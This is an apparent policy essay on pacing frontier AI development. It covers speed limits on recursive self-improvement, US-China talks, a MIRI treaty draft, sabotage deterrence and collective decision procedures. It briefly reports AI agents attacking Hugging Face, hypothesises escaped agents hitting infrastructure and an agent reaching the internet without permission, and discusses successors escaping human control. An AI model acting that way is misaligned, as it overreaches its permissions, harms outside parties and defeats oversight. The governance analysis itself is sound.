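In late November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law with five elements in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The speed limit would require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic may lengthen its own 14-day wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

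A 14-day wait is very short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes six more generations of models after self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days total 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days total 12 to 18 months. The longer waits would therefore provide roughly the extra year that Amodei says could greatly reduce the risk, but the 14-day wait his company has adopted would not. Both totals are upper limits on the delay, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. In the test case, a 14-day rule would let the run go ahead and would delay the successor's own research by two weeks.

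| Proposal | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| International effort to build pacing tools | The US and China have announced "joint guardrails" without details |
| Embedded evaluators | At work in Anthropic and OpenAI, though thezvi finds that they lack the full access promised |
| Shared limits among developers in democracies | None, and antitrust law may forbid them |
| Limits on self-improvement | Anthropic's 14-day wait; no law |
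| Coordination with China | An incident channel and a dialogue agreed; no limit on development |
| International institution | None |

So far each developer has acted alone, including in the pauses and delays at OpenAI and Anthropic. An agreement would add limits that a company accepts only if a rival accepts the same ones, and no company has yet accepted such a limit.

### Washington and Beijing

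Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that the U.S. and Chinese governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, even as Donald Trump publicly rejected guardrails. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, they announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it isn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to report.

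Even a modest communication channel between rivals could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. If escaped agents attacked a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might reasonably suspect the US government, and a quick admission would matter a lot. But the channel helps only after something has gone wrong.

Neither Trump nor Xi agreed to slow AI development. Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more and saw no reason to open up to China while ahead. Before the summit, he had written that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Xi's public remarks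 were about keeping AI under human control.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent hoped for more from the next meeting, in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He still described the incident channel as something they had agreed to set up.

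On 19 November in Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against security risks. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of their meeting describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

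The next day, Trump announced in Washington that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be, how they would apply or when the two sides would negotiate them. Trump later said that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations", but not if they destroyed "trillions of dollars of value".

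Bessent gave the only specific example, saying that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). They put nothing in writing, according to VOA, and the Chinese account does not mention military limits, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Joe Biden and Xi had made a similar but narrower commitment in November 2024 that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

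Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, the next obvious chance to define the guardrails.

The American statements suggest a problem harder to solve than an assurance game. "Whoever wins SI wins," Trump said on 20 November, and Bessent told CNBC that the United States "must stay ahead". If winning is worth that much, each side would rather race while the other holds back than have both slow down. Trump may even prefer both sides going fast to both going slowly, because he thinks the United States is winning. In that case he has no dilemma, and no amount of verification would make him want a deal. He would want one only if he became more afraid of the technology or less sure of his lead.

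Bessent said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". That also describes the incident channel, and both may have been possible because neither requires either side to give up anything in the race.

The Chinese government has asked for common rules but not for slower development. In July Xi called for shared governance and technical standards. The state-run Global Times responded to Amodei's September essay by accusing the United States of trying to curb China and "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony", according to Alberto. That objection has some force. Amodei wants to slow development and also keep advanced chips from China, so China would be agreeing to stay behind. A country that is behind will want something in return for a freeze, such as access to chips or the best models, and no American proposal offers that.

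These public statements are weak evidence of what either leader would accept in private, because a leader who wants concessions has good reason to sound happy to race.

### A treaty that caps training

The most complete draft of a binding deal comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. Their *International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would begin with the United States and China and later add other countries. It has four main parts.

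- No one may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Developers must declare smaller runs above 10^22 FLOP and let inspectors monitor them.
- Owners must move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s to a monitored site.
- Members ban research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify.
- Members may act against a country that pursues superintelligence anyway, starting with measures such as trade restrictions and going as far as sabotage.

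The limits are consistent with each other, because 16 hidden H100s running at 40% of their rated speed would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. In the test case, the evaluators' disagreement would not matter, because the run would be about 1,900 times the cap.

One objection is that the countries and companies that would have to sign have the most to lose. The cap is a tenth of the level at which the EU's stricter duties begin, so every frontier developer would have to stop building better models. The MIRI researchers accept that the political will doesn't exist yet. They wrote the draft so that governments would have something to adopt if a disaster or a frightening discovery changed their minds. Unlike the Baruch Plan, the draft would require both sides to stop together, which the country that is behind may find easier to accept. But the United States would give up a larger lead,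 and Trump has just rejected far weaker rules.

Another objection is that a research ban means policing ideas, which inspectors can't detect by satellite. The cap needs the ban because better algorithms make any fixed limit less effective over time. If the ban slowed efficiency growth from threefold to 1.5 times a year, a run at the cap would be worth only 3.4 times as much after three years, instead of 27 times. Supporters reply that relatively few people can do frontier research, so governments could interview them, watch for suspicious projects and protect whistleblowers. That reply is weaker now that AI systems have begun to do the research. Someone who holds the weights of a good enough model could run it on the few chips that the treaty leaves unmonitored, although those chips would limit how many AI researchers they could run. At monitored sites, inspectors would have to tell research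 from ordinary use, which is the least developed part of verification.

Amodei's two main objections to a pause also apply. He thinks authoritarian states might develop advanced AI first and that the world would lose enormous benefits, such as cures for diseases. Chinese membership would answer most of the first objection if inspectors could verify compliance. As for the second, people could keep using existing models but would have to do without better ones until the members agreed it was safe to continue, and the draft doesn't set a date for that.

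Governments could start with a narrower deal. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. The deal reduced fallout, but the tests moved underground and the arms race went on. An AI treaty that covered only very large training runs would probably have a similar effect, because developers would use the spare chips for experiments and automated research. It would, however, be much easier to check than MIRI's proposed treaty.

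### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Rivals might also restrain each other without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival gain a monopoly on superintelligence. They call the resulting deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer.

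The threat escalates in stages. A government would begin by spying on the rival project. It could then secretly tamper with a training run or recruit an insider to do so. After that, it could move on to open cyberattacks against data centres and power supplies, and finally bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think this already roughly describes the relationship between the great powers. They want governments to make that relationship more stable by being clear about what would trigger an attack, and by building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

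In the two-player game, rivals use spies to detect attempts to race ahead and sabotage to punish them. If spies detect half of these attempts, and sabotage then destroys everything the racer would have gained (5), the expected penalty is 2.5. That is well above the minimum of 1, so the threat can deter racing without working every time.

Deciding what should trigger an attack is a serious problem, however. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas a developer can automate its research gradually. Claude came to lead a quarter of Anthropic's AI R&D within six months, but there was no particular day when a foreign government would have had an obvious reason to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest treating fully automated AI research as the danger sign. A spy inside the company might well notice that, but employees at both companies would have trouble saying exactly when they had reached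 it, and a government that waited to be certain might act too late.

Sabotage may also fail to set a project back far enough. In 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor, and Saddam Hussein responded with a larger, secret weapons programme. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed roughly 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, and Iran replaced them fairly quickly. AI would be harder to destroy than a reactor, since a developer can keep copies of the model's weights in several places. Defenders of the strategy answer that an attacker could strike repeatedly, and only has to convince its rival that a sprint for dominance won't succeed. That is a fair answer for a training run that needs one enormous data centre, but a weaker one for research on many small clusters.

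Attacking American data centres would also risk war with a nuclear power, so leaders might doubt that anyone would do it, at least on suspicion alone. Secret cyberattacks are a more believable threat and less likely to escalate, but they are easy to mistake for something else. A foreign agency, a careless engineer or the model itself could corrupt a training run, and a government that guessed the wrong cause could retaliate against an innocent country. The incident channel would be useful here if both sides believed what they heard on it.

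The threat is also lopsided. The United States has most of the world's AI compute, so it has many more data centres to protect than China, but it could lose several and still be ahead. Secrecy also becomes more valuable when a rival attacks what it can see, so both governments might hide or bury their best projects. That would make an honest agreement harder to verify later.

Finally, MAIM discourages one country from suddenly pulling ahead, but it doesn't stop two countries from accelerating together to just below the point at which either would attack. In the test case, a foreign government that learned of the run might sabotage it. But that government would have less evidence about the danger than the evaluators have, and if it feared falling behind, it would have reason to attack a safe run too.

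A treaty and a threat of sabotage overlap. MIRI's draft treaty allows sabotage as a last resort, and MAIM depends on some of the same openness as a treaty, because a government that can see into a rival's projects is less likely to attack a harmless project. The two approaches differ mainly in who decides that a party has broken the rules. Treaty members would have inspectors' evidence and a procedure for judging it, whereas under MAIM each government decides for itself, so the most frightened government would decide first.

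### What UN bodies can contribute

The UN can't make the United States or China slow down. The General Assembly can recommend action but can't order it. The Security Council can adopt binding decisions, but both countries have a veto.

UN bodies can still provide shared evidence. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, although the United States voted against. The panel publishes a yearly summary of what is known about AI's risks and benefits. Governments that share an estimate of the danger are more likely to agree that mutual restraint is worthwhile. But the panel is not allowed to tell governments what to do, and its work excludes military AI. It also has no right to inspect developers, so on self-improvement it will mostly have to rely on what companies choose to publish.

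The UN also gives a voice to countries that build no frontier models. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects to Amodei's second step because an agreement among rich democracies leaves out many of the people an accident would harm. It proposes a General Assembly process on verification, with a central role for the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks. A body with broader legitimacy would eventually certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. The work on verification is more realistic, since the two countries with most of the chips are unlikely to give such a body the power to restrict systems soon.

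A UN process could develop chip registries and inspection methods before Washington and Beijing have agreed on any limit for inspectors to check. The treaty banning all nuclear tests is a good precedent. The General Assembly adopted it in 1996 after India had blocked it in the usual negotiating forum. It has never entered into force, because countries including the United States and China have not ratified it. But its preparatory organisation still built a worldwide network of more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories, which detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests.

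## Procedures by which many parties could decide

A monitoring network can reveal a forbidden test or training run, but governments still have to agree on how to respond. They can use a collective decision mechanism to settle this, but the same people with the same opinions can reach opposite decisions under different rules.

| Who takes part | Steps | Questions it suits | How someone could capture it |
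|---|---|---|---|
| States or shareholders | Agree on each member's votes and the threshold, then vote on proposals | How to share costs, chips and benefits | Bias the formula for votes, or buy small members' support |
| A representative sample of citizens | Draw people by lot, let them hear evidence and discuss it, then vote | Which goals and risks are acceptable | Choose the question, the witnesses or the moderators |
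| Experts | Appoint a panel, show it the evidence, collect separate estimates and combine them | Whether a particular system is dangerous | Pay or appoint friendly experts, or withhold evidence |
| Traders in a market | Define the outcome that settles the bets, let people trade, read the price | Forecasts that events will soon test | Spend money to move the price, or influence the outcome |

### Votes and voting power

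States and shareholders that pay more usually want more votes, but a member's share of the votes can be a poor measure of its power. In the 1960s the lawyer John Banzhaf examined a county board in New York State whose six members had 115 votes between them. One member had 21 votes, 18% of the total, but could never change a result, because any two of the three largest members had a majority and nobody could win without two of them.

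A member is decisive when a proposal passes with its vote and fails without it. Banzhaf's index is a member's share of all such cases, counted across all members.

Suppose four countries run an AI project and have 52%, 16%, 16% and 16% of the votes. Each can vote yes or no, so there are 16 possible combinations of votes.

| Votes needed | Partners the largest country needs | Its index | Index of each small country | Results that pass, out of 16 |
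|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | None | 100% | 0% | 8 |
| 60% | One | 70% | 10% | 7 |
| 70% | Two | 40% | 20% | 4 |
| 85% | Three | 25% | 25% | 1 |

At a 60% threshold, a proposal passes if the largest country and at least one other support it, which happens in seven of the 16 possible results. The largest country is decisive in all seven. Each of the three small countries is decisive in only one, where it is the largest country's sole partner, so the largest country's index is 7 out of 10. At 70%, the proposal passes in four results. The largest country is decisive in all four and each small country in two, so the largest country's index is 4 out of 10.

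Raising the threshold from 60% to two-thirds would change nothing here, because the largest country and one partner have 68%. The largest country also has a veto at every threshold, since the other three have only 48% together. Those three could still gain by always voting as a bloc, which would raise their combined index at the 60% threshold from 30% to 50%. Forethought similarly advises America's allies to form a coalition before they negotiate over "Intelsat for AGI".

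That design lets the United States make ordinary decisions alone, and its two-thirds threshold for major decisions may protect the allies less than it seems to. If only the nine founders voted at first, the United States would have 52 of 67 points, or 78%, enough to make major decisions alone, such as setting limits on the model's goals. If every share eventually carried votes, the United States would need about 15 more points to reach two-thirds, roughly what the other eight founders hold together.

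Forethought's main proposal requires six of the nine founders to agree, which would help the allies more. Counting only the founders, this rule would cut the American index of voting power from 100% to 25% and give each ally about 9%. The United States would keep its veto but would need five allies to pass anything.

Members can also fight over the formula that sets the votes. The original Intelsat counted long-distance domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, as part of telephone traffic, which raised the American share, according to Forethought. An AI agreement that tied votes to compute would reward members for building data centres, which is the opposite of what a pacing agreement needs. Votes tied to shareholdings favour whoever invested first. One reader of Bostrom's proposal for open global investment replied that early shareholders' stakes would have to be massively diluted.

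Small members may also sell their votes. The economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that US aid to a country rose by 59% while it held a temporary seat on the UN Security Council.

### What happens when a vote fails

High thresholds protect small members from bad decisions, but they also block good ones. If each of the four countries were equally likely to vote yes or no, a proposal would pass half the time under a simple majority, a quarter of the time at 70% and about 6% of the time at 85%. Major decisions at the International Monetary Fund need 85% of the votes, and the United States holds about 16.5%, so it can block them alone. In 2010 the Fund's governors agreed to give emerging economies more votes, but the change took effect only in 2016, after the US Congress approved it.

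When no side reaches the threshold, the default applies. Suppose the largest country and one partner want the run in the test case, and the other two oppose it. At a 70% threshold, a motion to start the run gets 68% and fails. If the run has already begun, a motion to stop it gets 32% and also fails. The countries hold the same views in both cases, but the run goes ahead only if it has already begun.

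If research continues by default, its supporters can keep the AI system improving just by preventing agreement. If research stops by default, any member with a veto can demand favours in return for its vote. In the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, a single deputy could end a session of parliament and cancel the laws passed in it, and in the 18th century Russia and Prussia paid deputies to do so.

For a run like the one in the test case, the consequences of a mistake favour stopping by default. Delaying a safe run by three months is expensive, but no later vote can recall a successor that has escaped human control. The argument is weaker if a rival outside the agreement keeps going, because someone less careful could then take the lead during the delay.

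An agreement can also set different thresholds for starting and stopping a run. If the four countries required 70% to start a run but only 40% to stop one, the three small countries could stop it together, but one or two of them could not. They might use that power to bargain over something unrelated. To limit this, a stop order could expire after 30 days unless an independent panel found evidence of danger.

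### What the public has helped to decide

Developers have tried collective procedures mainly for deciding how chatbots should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit research group, asked the public to help write a "constitution", the list of principles that Anthropic uses in training. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,002 American adults submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers removed duplicates and statements they considered irrelevant or offensive, which left 275.

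They then divided the participants into two groups, each made up of people with similar opinions. They scored each statement by estimating the probability that a member of each group agreed with it and multiplying the two probabilities. A statement backed by 95% of the first group and 40% of the second scores 0.38, while one backed by 70% of both scores 0.49. If the first group were three times as large as the second, 81% of all participants would back the 0.38 statement, but it would still rank lower. The cut-off was 0.723, equivalent to about 85% support in both groups.

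*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that a collective constitution is a kind of majority rule. The scoring method partly addresses this objection, because a large group can't outvote a smaller one. But it protects only the groups that the software identifies, and a minority within one of them can still be outvoted.

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one written by Anthropic and the other by members of the public. About half the ideas in the public's version also appeared in Anthropic's, but the public put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. The two models did equally well in language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's version showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. Members of the public can therefore write principles that work in training, which is relevant to choosing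 a successor's goals. But the researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution.

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. Each team had to involve at least 500 people. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), one team produced guidelines that over 72% of Democrats, independents and Republicans supported, even on vaccines. Many teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. A single vote is therefore a weak basis for goals that one AI system may pass on to the next. People recruited online were more optimistic about AI, so a poorly chosen sample could favour faster AI development.

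In 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four possible answers to each of several prompts. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares their rankings with those of an AI model that applied the company's Model Spec. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time and differed mostly on political content, sexual content and conspiracy theories. OpenAI then decided through an internal review which changes to make to the Spec. The company did not show the final proposals to the participants, so it doesn't know whether they would have approved.

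Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine" helps people with different views write a statement they can all support. Each person writes an opinion privately. One language model drafts possible group statements, and another predicts how each person would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election. People then rank the leading drafts, criticise the winner, and vote again on revised versions.

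Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested an AI mediator in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK, reported in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, though the human mediators were not professionals. After people used the system, the gap between the shares of a group on each side of an issue widened by about eight percentage points. The gap did not change when people only read each other's opinions. In a virtual assembly of 200 people, support for easier asylum rules rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit did not change.

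The system doesn't check facts, and the virtual assembly heard no expert witnesses. This limits the system's use in the test case, where the evaluators disagree about whether the run is safe. A statement they could all sign might be too vague to base a decision on. Using the developer's own AI system as mediator would also be a mistake, because that system has asked for the compute.

### Citizens' assemblies

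A citizens' assembly gives people more time and evidence than a survey does. The Irish assembly that met from 2016 considered abortion over five weekends, heard from lawyers, doctors and campaigners, and recommended legalising it. Voters agreed by 66% to 34% in a 2018 referendum.

Recent assemblies on AI have been smaller. A jury of 24 people met in Ireland from September to December 2024 and made 25 recommendations on AI in healthcare, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland wrote 20 proposals on the role of AI in society. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) includes these proposals and a survey of 734 people. In spring 2026, 99 people attended a one-day assembly in Edinburgh, which covered subjects including skills, infrastructure,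 health data and democratic oversight, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*. The participants were stakeholders, and an assembly of stakeholders is easier to fill with interested parties than a random sample.

Ireland may hold a national citizens' assembly on AI. A parliamentary committee called for one in December 2025, as RTÉ reported, and repeated the call in June, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

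| Exercise | Subject | What happened to the result |
|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | A chatbot's principles | Researchers trained an experimental model |
| OpenAI's ten grants | Rules for model behaviour | Not binding |
| OpenAI's collective alignment | A chatbot's answers | OpenAI adopted some changes |
| Habermas Machine | British public policy | Research only |
| Irish jury | AI in healthcare | Recommendations |
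| Swiss assembly | AI in society | Proposals |
| Edinburgh event | AI and data policy | Recommendations |

None of these exercises decided how much compute AI research gets, what direction it takes or whether it pauses. The developers' experiments came closest to the third of the six decisions, since a model's principles are part of its goals, but the company kept the final decision.

Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, cite Marci Harris of the civic technology group POPVOX, who argues that such exercises are merely "market research" unless they bind someone. That is a little harsh, because OpenAI changed its rules in response to the 2025 survey. But several of the teams OpenAI had funded in 2023 had the impression that the company wasn't very interested in their results. Participants in a more open discussion might decide they don't need AI at all, as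 Moats and Ganguly point out, but none of the developers' exercises asked people whether to build the next model.

Governments can ignore what a citizens' assembly proposes. Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's 2019–2020 climate convention "without filter", then rejected three of them, and the government and parliament weakened many others. An assembly has real power only if the law specifies what must happen after it votes. For example, the law could require the government to hold a referendum on the proposal or publish its reasons for rejecting it within a fixed time.

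### Combining experts' estimates

Most members of the public could not judge whether the test-case run is safe, but a panel of experts might. When the experts disagree, the decision depends on how the panel combines their views. Suppose five evaluators put the chance of losing control of the successor at 1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 30%, and the rules forbid a run with a risk above 5%. The run goes ahead if the panel uses the median, which is 2%, but not if it uses the mean, which is 8.8%.

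The median is harder to manipulate, because the most worried evaluator could raise their estimate from 30% to 90% without changing the median. But it also doesn't reflect a real danger that only one evaluator has found. The panel can reduce this problem by having the evaluators explain their estimates anonymously and then revise them. Whoever sets up the panel should choose the formula before anyone sees the estimates, so they can't pick the one that gives the result they want.

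A panel that only advises might not change the decision. In November 2020, ten of eleven outside advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration voted that a trial of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab did not provide primary evidence that it worked, and the eleventh was uncertain. The agency approved the drug seven months later, and its maker discontinued it in 2024.

### Quadratic voting

Quadratic voting lets people show how strongly they feel about an issue, which ordinary votes don't. Each voter gets a budget of credits to spend across many issues. Casting n votes on one issue takes n² credits, so one vote takes 1 credit, two take 4 and three take 9. Because each extra vote takes more credits than the last, people spend heavily only on what matters most to them. In 2019, Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used the method to rank spending bills.

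In the test case, suppose seven organisations have 100 credits each for the year's decisions. Five mildly favour the run and spend 4 credits each, which gives them 10 votes in total. Two strongly oppose it and spend 64 each, which gives them 16. The two opponents block the run although they are outnumbered, but they have only 36 credits each left for the year's other decisions.

The most serious weakness of quadratic voting is that voters can gain by splitting up or colluding. One organisation can buy 10 votes with 100 credits. If it divides the same credits among four subsidiaries, each can buy 5 votes, for 20 in total. Officials can check citizens' identities, but that doesn't stop companies from creating subsidiaries or governments from trading favours.

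Even when voters are honest, quadratic voting measures how much they care, not how much they know. A developer with $9 billion of compute at stake will care a great deal about its run, whether or not the run is safe. The method would work better for dividing compute between research projects, which is mostly a question of priorities. There is little evidence from AI governance. According to Moats and Ganguly, one of OpenAI's ten teams compared quadratic and ranked voting with disabled people in the United States and people from the Global South. The team found no significant difference between the two groups in their satisfaction with either method.

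### Futarchy

In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson proposed futarchy, a system in which people vote on what they want to achieve and betting markets choose how to achieve it.

1. Legislators or citizens agree on a score from 0 to 100 for how well things have gone after two years, perhaps combining medical progress, economic growth and the number of serious AI accidents.
2. Traders buy and sell two contracts, each of which pays $1 for every point of the score. One applies only if the run goes ahead and the other only if it doesn't. Once the decision is made, the organisers cancel all trades in the contract that no longer applies and refund the money.
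3. If the contract for going ahead has the higher price, the run starts.

The idea is attractive because traders can profit from what they know and lose money when they are wrong. A developer could try to push up the price of going ahead, but this would offer better-informed traders an easy profit. Experiments by Hanson and colleagues suggest that such manipulation often fails, but in this market the best-informed traders would mostly be the developer's own staff.

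The worst problem for futarchy in the test case is that nobody can collect a bet after a catastrophe. Suppose refusing the run would lead to a score of 78, while going ahead has a 95% chance of leading to a score of 80 and a 5% chance of a disaster that brings the score to 0 and makes money worthless. Going ahead has an expected score of 76, so refusal is better. But traders care only about outcomes in which they get paid, so the contract for going ahead trades near $80 and the run is approved. The organisers could settle the bets earlier, based on what a panel finds after three months, but traders would then be predicting only the panel's findings.

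Prices can also mislead if traders expect approval only when secret test results are good. The contract for going ahead will then be expensive because of those results, not because the run itself does any good. The usual remedy is to make some decisions by lottery, so that traders can't infer anything about the circumstances from an approval, but nobody should start a possibly dangerous training run that way.

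MetaDAO, a cryptocurrency organisation, has used a form of futarchy since 2023. It mostly measures success by the price of a digital token, which traders can check within days, so its experience is weak evidence of how futarchy would work for training runs. For AI, it would be safer to use prediction markets to provide forecasts to people who decide by other means.

### Speed, secrecy and delegation

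Public procedures are often too slow for individual training runs. Ireland's jury on AI in healthcare took about four months, longer than the test-case run. Reforms with wide consultation can take far longer. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* describes a 20-year redesign of the American system for allocating donated kidneys, in which patients, doctors and advocates took part.

The public can still make rules in advance for experts to apply. In 1984 a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that scientists not keep human embryos alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days. Parliament adopted the limit in 1990 and created an authority to license each research project. The authority's chair can't be a doctor or an embryo researcher. The limit was easy to accept at first because scientists couldn't keep embryos alive for nearly that long until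 2016, whereas a limit on self-improving AI would restrict its developers immediately.

The six decisions leave different amounts of time.

| Decision | Time usually available | Who could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Compute between actors | Months or years | States, by weighted vote |
| Compute within a developer | Months for minimum shares, days for individual projects | A public body sets the safety share; managers allocate the rest |
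| Research direction and the successor's goals | Months for principles, weeks for details | Citizens choose principles; experts test whether training follows them |
| Starting a run | Weeks | A standing expert panel, under rules set in advance |
| Stopping a run | Minutes or hours | Staff on duty, with review afterwards |
| Internal use and release | Weeks | The expert panel, with an appeal |
| Changing the rules | Months or years | A legislature or treaty members, by a high threshold |

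A standing panel could rule on the test-case request within 30 days if the developer had to submit its evidence with the request. In the accelerating case of the growth model, 30 days is about a sixth of the time the first doubling of software efficiency takes, but a third of the time the sixth doubling takes. The pressure to shorten the review would therefore be greatest when the AI system was improving fastest.

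Staff need the authority to make an emergency stop without waiting for a panel. But that authority isn't enough if they don't understand what they are seeing, as happened in the Hugging Face attack. The rules should name specific signs that require a stop, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission, so that staff don't have to judge the danger first.

Some evidence must stay secret because it would help rivals or attackers. Ordinary citizens can handle secret evidence, as members of American grand juries do when they decide whether to charge someone with a crime. But grand juries usually hear only the prosecutor's side and almost always approve the charges. A panel that examined a developer's secrets would need its own staff to look for contrary evidence, and should publish its decision even if it had to withhold some of the reasons.

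Delegated power also needs a deadline. Under a 1973 US law, a president who sends troops into hostilities without Congress's approval must report it within 48 hours and normally withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress agrees. In 2011 Barack Obama continued air strikes in Libya beyond that deadline, arguing that they did not count as hostilities. A developer could make a similar argument about what counts as a new training run. This would be harder if its permission covered a fixed amount of compute and the chip supplier had to cut off access when the permission ran out.
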